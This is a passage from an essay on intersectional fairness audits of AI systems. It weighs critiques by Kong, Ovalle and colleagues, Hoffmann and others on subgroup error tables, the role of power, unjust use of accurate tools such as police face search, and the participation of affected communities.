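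An audit does not have to use the product's categories, though. An auditor could recruit non-binary passengers and record how they describe themselves, as Sony AI did with pronouns for FHIBE. Noticing that the category is missing is harder, and in this case someone who had been through the scanner pointed it out.

Kong is right that no stopping rule is safe, but a fallible rule need not be arbitrary. As Wang argues, the intended use narrows the list, although Wang calls knowledge of that use a "useful, though still not definitive, guide". The four rules also miss different groups, so combining them would catch more than any one rule alone. The invented hospital could use knowledge of speech recognition to choose its 16 groups, add any group that the law protects, search its other labels for unexpected differences in performance, and ask patients which groups it had missed.

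Gasdaglis and Madva offer a more general answer, arguing that the regress arises only if intersectionality is a general theory on which every category always changes every other. They prefer to treat it as a guiding principle. Investigators should act as if any category might work differently in combination with another, then find out which ones do. On this view, a hospital can stop at 16 groups for reasons it can state and later revise, without implying that a seventeenth doesn't matter.

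The dilemma means that an evaluator cannot use the table to certify that a model is fair to every combined group, because that would require results for all of them, which nobody can get. The evaluator can still use it to show that a model harms Black women, which requires results only for Black women and a suitable comparison group.

### What fairness papers leave out

Kong's criticism is based on a handful of papers. Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023) examined a larger sample in *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*. They searched Google Scholar for "intersectionality machine learning", found 75 relevant papers and kept the 30 published in AI venues. They checked these against six themes from a book on intersectionality by the sociologists Patricia Hill Collins and Sirma Bilge. Each theme had three or four questions, and a paper counted as engaging with the theme if it answered at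 least one, even implicitly.

| Theme | One of the questions | Papers engaging with it |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Do the authors consider combined categories? | 97% |
| Social inequality | Do they explain how social or historical context contributes to inequality? | 83% |
| Social justice | Do they give social justice as a motive? | 83% |
| Relationality | Do they discuss how social groups or structures relate to each other? | 60% |
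| Social context | Do they name their own social context? | 57% |
| Power | Do they mention power? | 53% |

Nearly every paper combined categories, but only about half mentioned power. The test was lenient, so these figures may overstate how well the field is doing. Only 7% of the papers addressed all three questions about relationality. Power came up in 64% of the papers that cited scholarship on intersectionality and 25% of those that did not, but the second group had only eight papers.

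Ovalle and colleagues also found that most discussions of power considered only the AI system, as if the software acted by itself. Few papers discussed who had chosen what the software should do. For example, the National Physical Laboratory's table of false positive rates for the UK police face search does not show who chose the threshold or why.

The review is limited because it covers the results of one search, and a single person may have rated as many as 19 of the 30 papers. A paper that never mentions power can still contain correct error rates, and a method for calculating confidence intervals may not need to discuss power. Ovalle and colleagues say that they "do not reject subgroup fairness outright", and they cite two papers full of tables as examples of good practice. They praise the model cards proposal for its openness about how a model works, and the study by Wang and colleagues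 for paying attention to the history of the groups it compares.

The narrow reading seems to be common even among specialists. In *Fairness Beyond the Algorithmic Frame*, Vethman, Smit and colleagues (2025) collected 268 papers mentioning intersectionality from two conferences on the ethics and social effects of AI. Only 63, about a quarter, fitted the broader interpretation. The team judged most papers by title and abstract, so it may have missed some that discussed power or social context only in the body.

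### Equal rates, fair rates and the production of advantage

Kong's third argument is that equal rates may not be fair. Suppose 30 white men and 3 Black women apply to a graduate programme in philosophy. An algorithm that admits a third of each group takes 10 white men and 1 Black woman. In a 2018 survey that Kong cites, Black people received 1.1% of US philosophy doctorates and made up 13.4% of the population. She argues that the algorithm may need to admit 2 or all 3 of the Black women to counteract that history.

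This objection is serious for equal selection rates but weaker for equal error rates. Nobody benefits from a speech recogniser that mishears them, so the hospital can try to lower every group's error rate without deciding who deserves more. Kong also gives no rule for choosing between two places and three. Whatever the right number is, the university would have to count applicants by race and gender together to know it had a problem.

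Hoffmann (2019), in *Where fairness fails*, objects to the habit of looking only at the worst-served group. She argues that discrimination law tends to address race or sex when it harms someone and seldom when it helps someone, and that research on fair algorithms has inherited this habit. But the same processes produce both advantage and disadvantage, so a repair aimed only at the disadvantaged leaves those processes in place.

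Kong imagines a company that uses a hiring tool and defines a successful employee as one who stays for four years and wins a promotion. The company has hardly ever promoted Asian women, so the tool learns to prefer white men. The company could force the tool to select every combined group at the same rate, but the tool would still rank applicants within each group by how closely they resembled the people the company used to promote. An auditor who checked only the tool's results for Asian women might never question how the company defines success.

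A table at least includes the best-served group, so evaluators can use it to study advantage. Wang and colleagues ranked combined groups in US census data by how many of their members had a favourable outcome, such as a high income. They also ranked the groups by how often a model correctly identified the members who had that outcome. The two rankings were highly correlated, even for models trained to be fair, so the groups that were already doing well tended to get better predictions. A single figure for the largest gap would not have shown this pattern. The rankings still do not show who chose the outcome or why, so Hoffmann's point still applies to that part of the problem.

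### Accurate tools and unjust use

Error rates describe what happens when someone uses a tool. They leave out how often people use it, and on whom. Suppose a police force searches for faces from two districts of equal size, and the software returns a wrong person in 2% of searches for either district (the numbers are invented):

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 100,000 | 100,000 |
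| Searches in a year | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Searches that return a wrong person | 180 | 20 |
| The same, if the error rate halves and searches triple | 270 | 30 |

An audit would find equal error rates, although the software returns a wrong person nine times as often in searches for District A. The last row shows how better accuracy can lead to more surveillance. If the force trusts the improved software and searches three times as often, the number of wrong results rises by half. Correct matches can also be unjust, for instance if the force pursues minor offences only in District A.

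The same error can also harm one person more than another. Hoffmann points out that people with money and time can more easily contest a wrong decision, even if everyone is equally likely to receive one. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities unfairly targeted 26,000 families for fraud. Vethman and colleagues note that this disproportionately harmed groups that were already marginalised, particularly people with dual nationality. They also ask whether a Black woman whom the police have racially profiled would care that errors were distributed more equally if she had little chance to challenge them.

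Hoffmann also applies this to Gender Shades. One of its aims was to get more varied faces into datasets and tests, which does not address how institutions use face recognition. She notes, however, that Buolamwini and Gebru have both raised that issue elsewhere. In *Terms of inclusion*, Hoffmann (2020) warns more generally that including more people does not solve the problem of pervasive data collection and surveillance. A woman the police already watch too closely may be worse off once their cameras recognise her reliably.

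An evaluator can partly address this by reporting searches, stops and arrests per 1,000 residents for each combined group, next to the error rates. The added figures would show the difference between the two districts, but someone would still have to judge whether it is unjust. District A might have more serious crime, and its residents might want the police to solve it.

### What measured disparities have achieved

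Measurement has led to some changes, which weakens the critics' worry. The companies that Gender Shades named cut their error rates for darker women, while competitors it had not named still had high error rates for this group. In Britain, police chiefs raised the threshold in response to the laboratory's then unpublished figures but soon reversed the change. The Home Office has since promised compulsory testing for bias.

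The published audit seems to have had more effect than the unpublished one, although the two cases differ in other ways. Microsoft could improve its product with little downside for its customers, while the police had to give up leads. In both cases, the people affected by the errors could not act on the results. Darker-skinned women had no say in Microsoft's training data, and Black women in the police database did not know there was a threshold they could dispute.

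### Joining measurement to participation

Kong, Ovalle and colleagues, and Vethman and colleagues all propose involving affected people. Before anyone builds a tool that predicts reoffending, Kong would bring in defendants, prisoners, advocates, social workers, police officers, lawyers and judges. They might decide that the tool should identify who needs help with housing or addiction instead of who should stay in jail longer. That would change what counts as an error, and so what an evaluator should measure. Ovalle and colleagues recommend designing systems together with the groups that earlier systems harmed, and Vethman and colleagues want communities to share ownership of projects.

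At the hospital, older Black patients could help decide which mistakes the test counts. They might care less about a misspelled drug name, which a pharmacist would catch, than about notes that leave out their description of pain. They could also ask for a way to correct their records, and for the hospital to stop using the software if errors rose above an agreed level. If the hospital can ignore what they say, it is at most consulting them.

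Participation has problems similar to those of the table. A hospital that invites five older Black women to a meeting has also chosen a sample, and the women may disagree with each other or with those who did not attend. Gasdaglis and Madva argue that people who study oppression should defer to those who experience it, but they add that Black feminist thought is not uniform, so someone must still decide whom to defer to. Vethman and colleagues tested their own recommendations on 27 people from AI development and research teams, which shows what practitioners think of the advice but not whether it helps the affected communities.

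Participation also cannot replace measurement. A rejected applicant usually cannot know that a hiring tool also rejected most people like her, and a patient may never see a mistake in the notes. Only someone who compares many cases can find such patterns.

### Objections to measuring at all

Most of these criticisms are against treating the table as sufficient. Himmelreich and colleagues, who work on the statistics of small groups, agree that a commitment to intersectionality probably requires more than estimating how well models perform. Hoffmann says she is not offering a "fatal diagnosis" of fairness research. A few objections also count against doing the analysis at all.

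One criticism concerns tools that should not exist. Ovalle and colleagues criticise researchers who use the prediction of reoffending as a standard test for fairness methods, because the records behind it come from selective policing. In their view, work that makes such a tool look fairer helps to preserve it. Mirsch (2025), in *Toward Substantive Intersectional Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that the right decision is sometimes a principled refusal to deploy a system. An audit can inform that decision only if the people who commission it are willing to consider abandoning the system. Evaluators can ask about this before they start, and decline the work if the answer is no.

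Another objection concerns the labels. One paper in the review by Ovalle and colleagues used software to guess employees' gender from their first names. This imposes a category on people who did not choose it, and the guess is likely to be wrong most often for those who do not fit the software's assumptions. The objection is decisive against that method, but it is much weaker when people describe themselves and have agreed to the use of their data.

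Davis and Williams (2026) argue in *The Injustice of Fairness* that efforts to make algorithms fair keep failing, and that the aim should instead be "algorithmic reparation", meaning repair and redress for harm. But redress also depends on records. A scheme to compensate people whom the police wrongly arrested after a face search would first have to find them, and few such arrests are on record.
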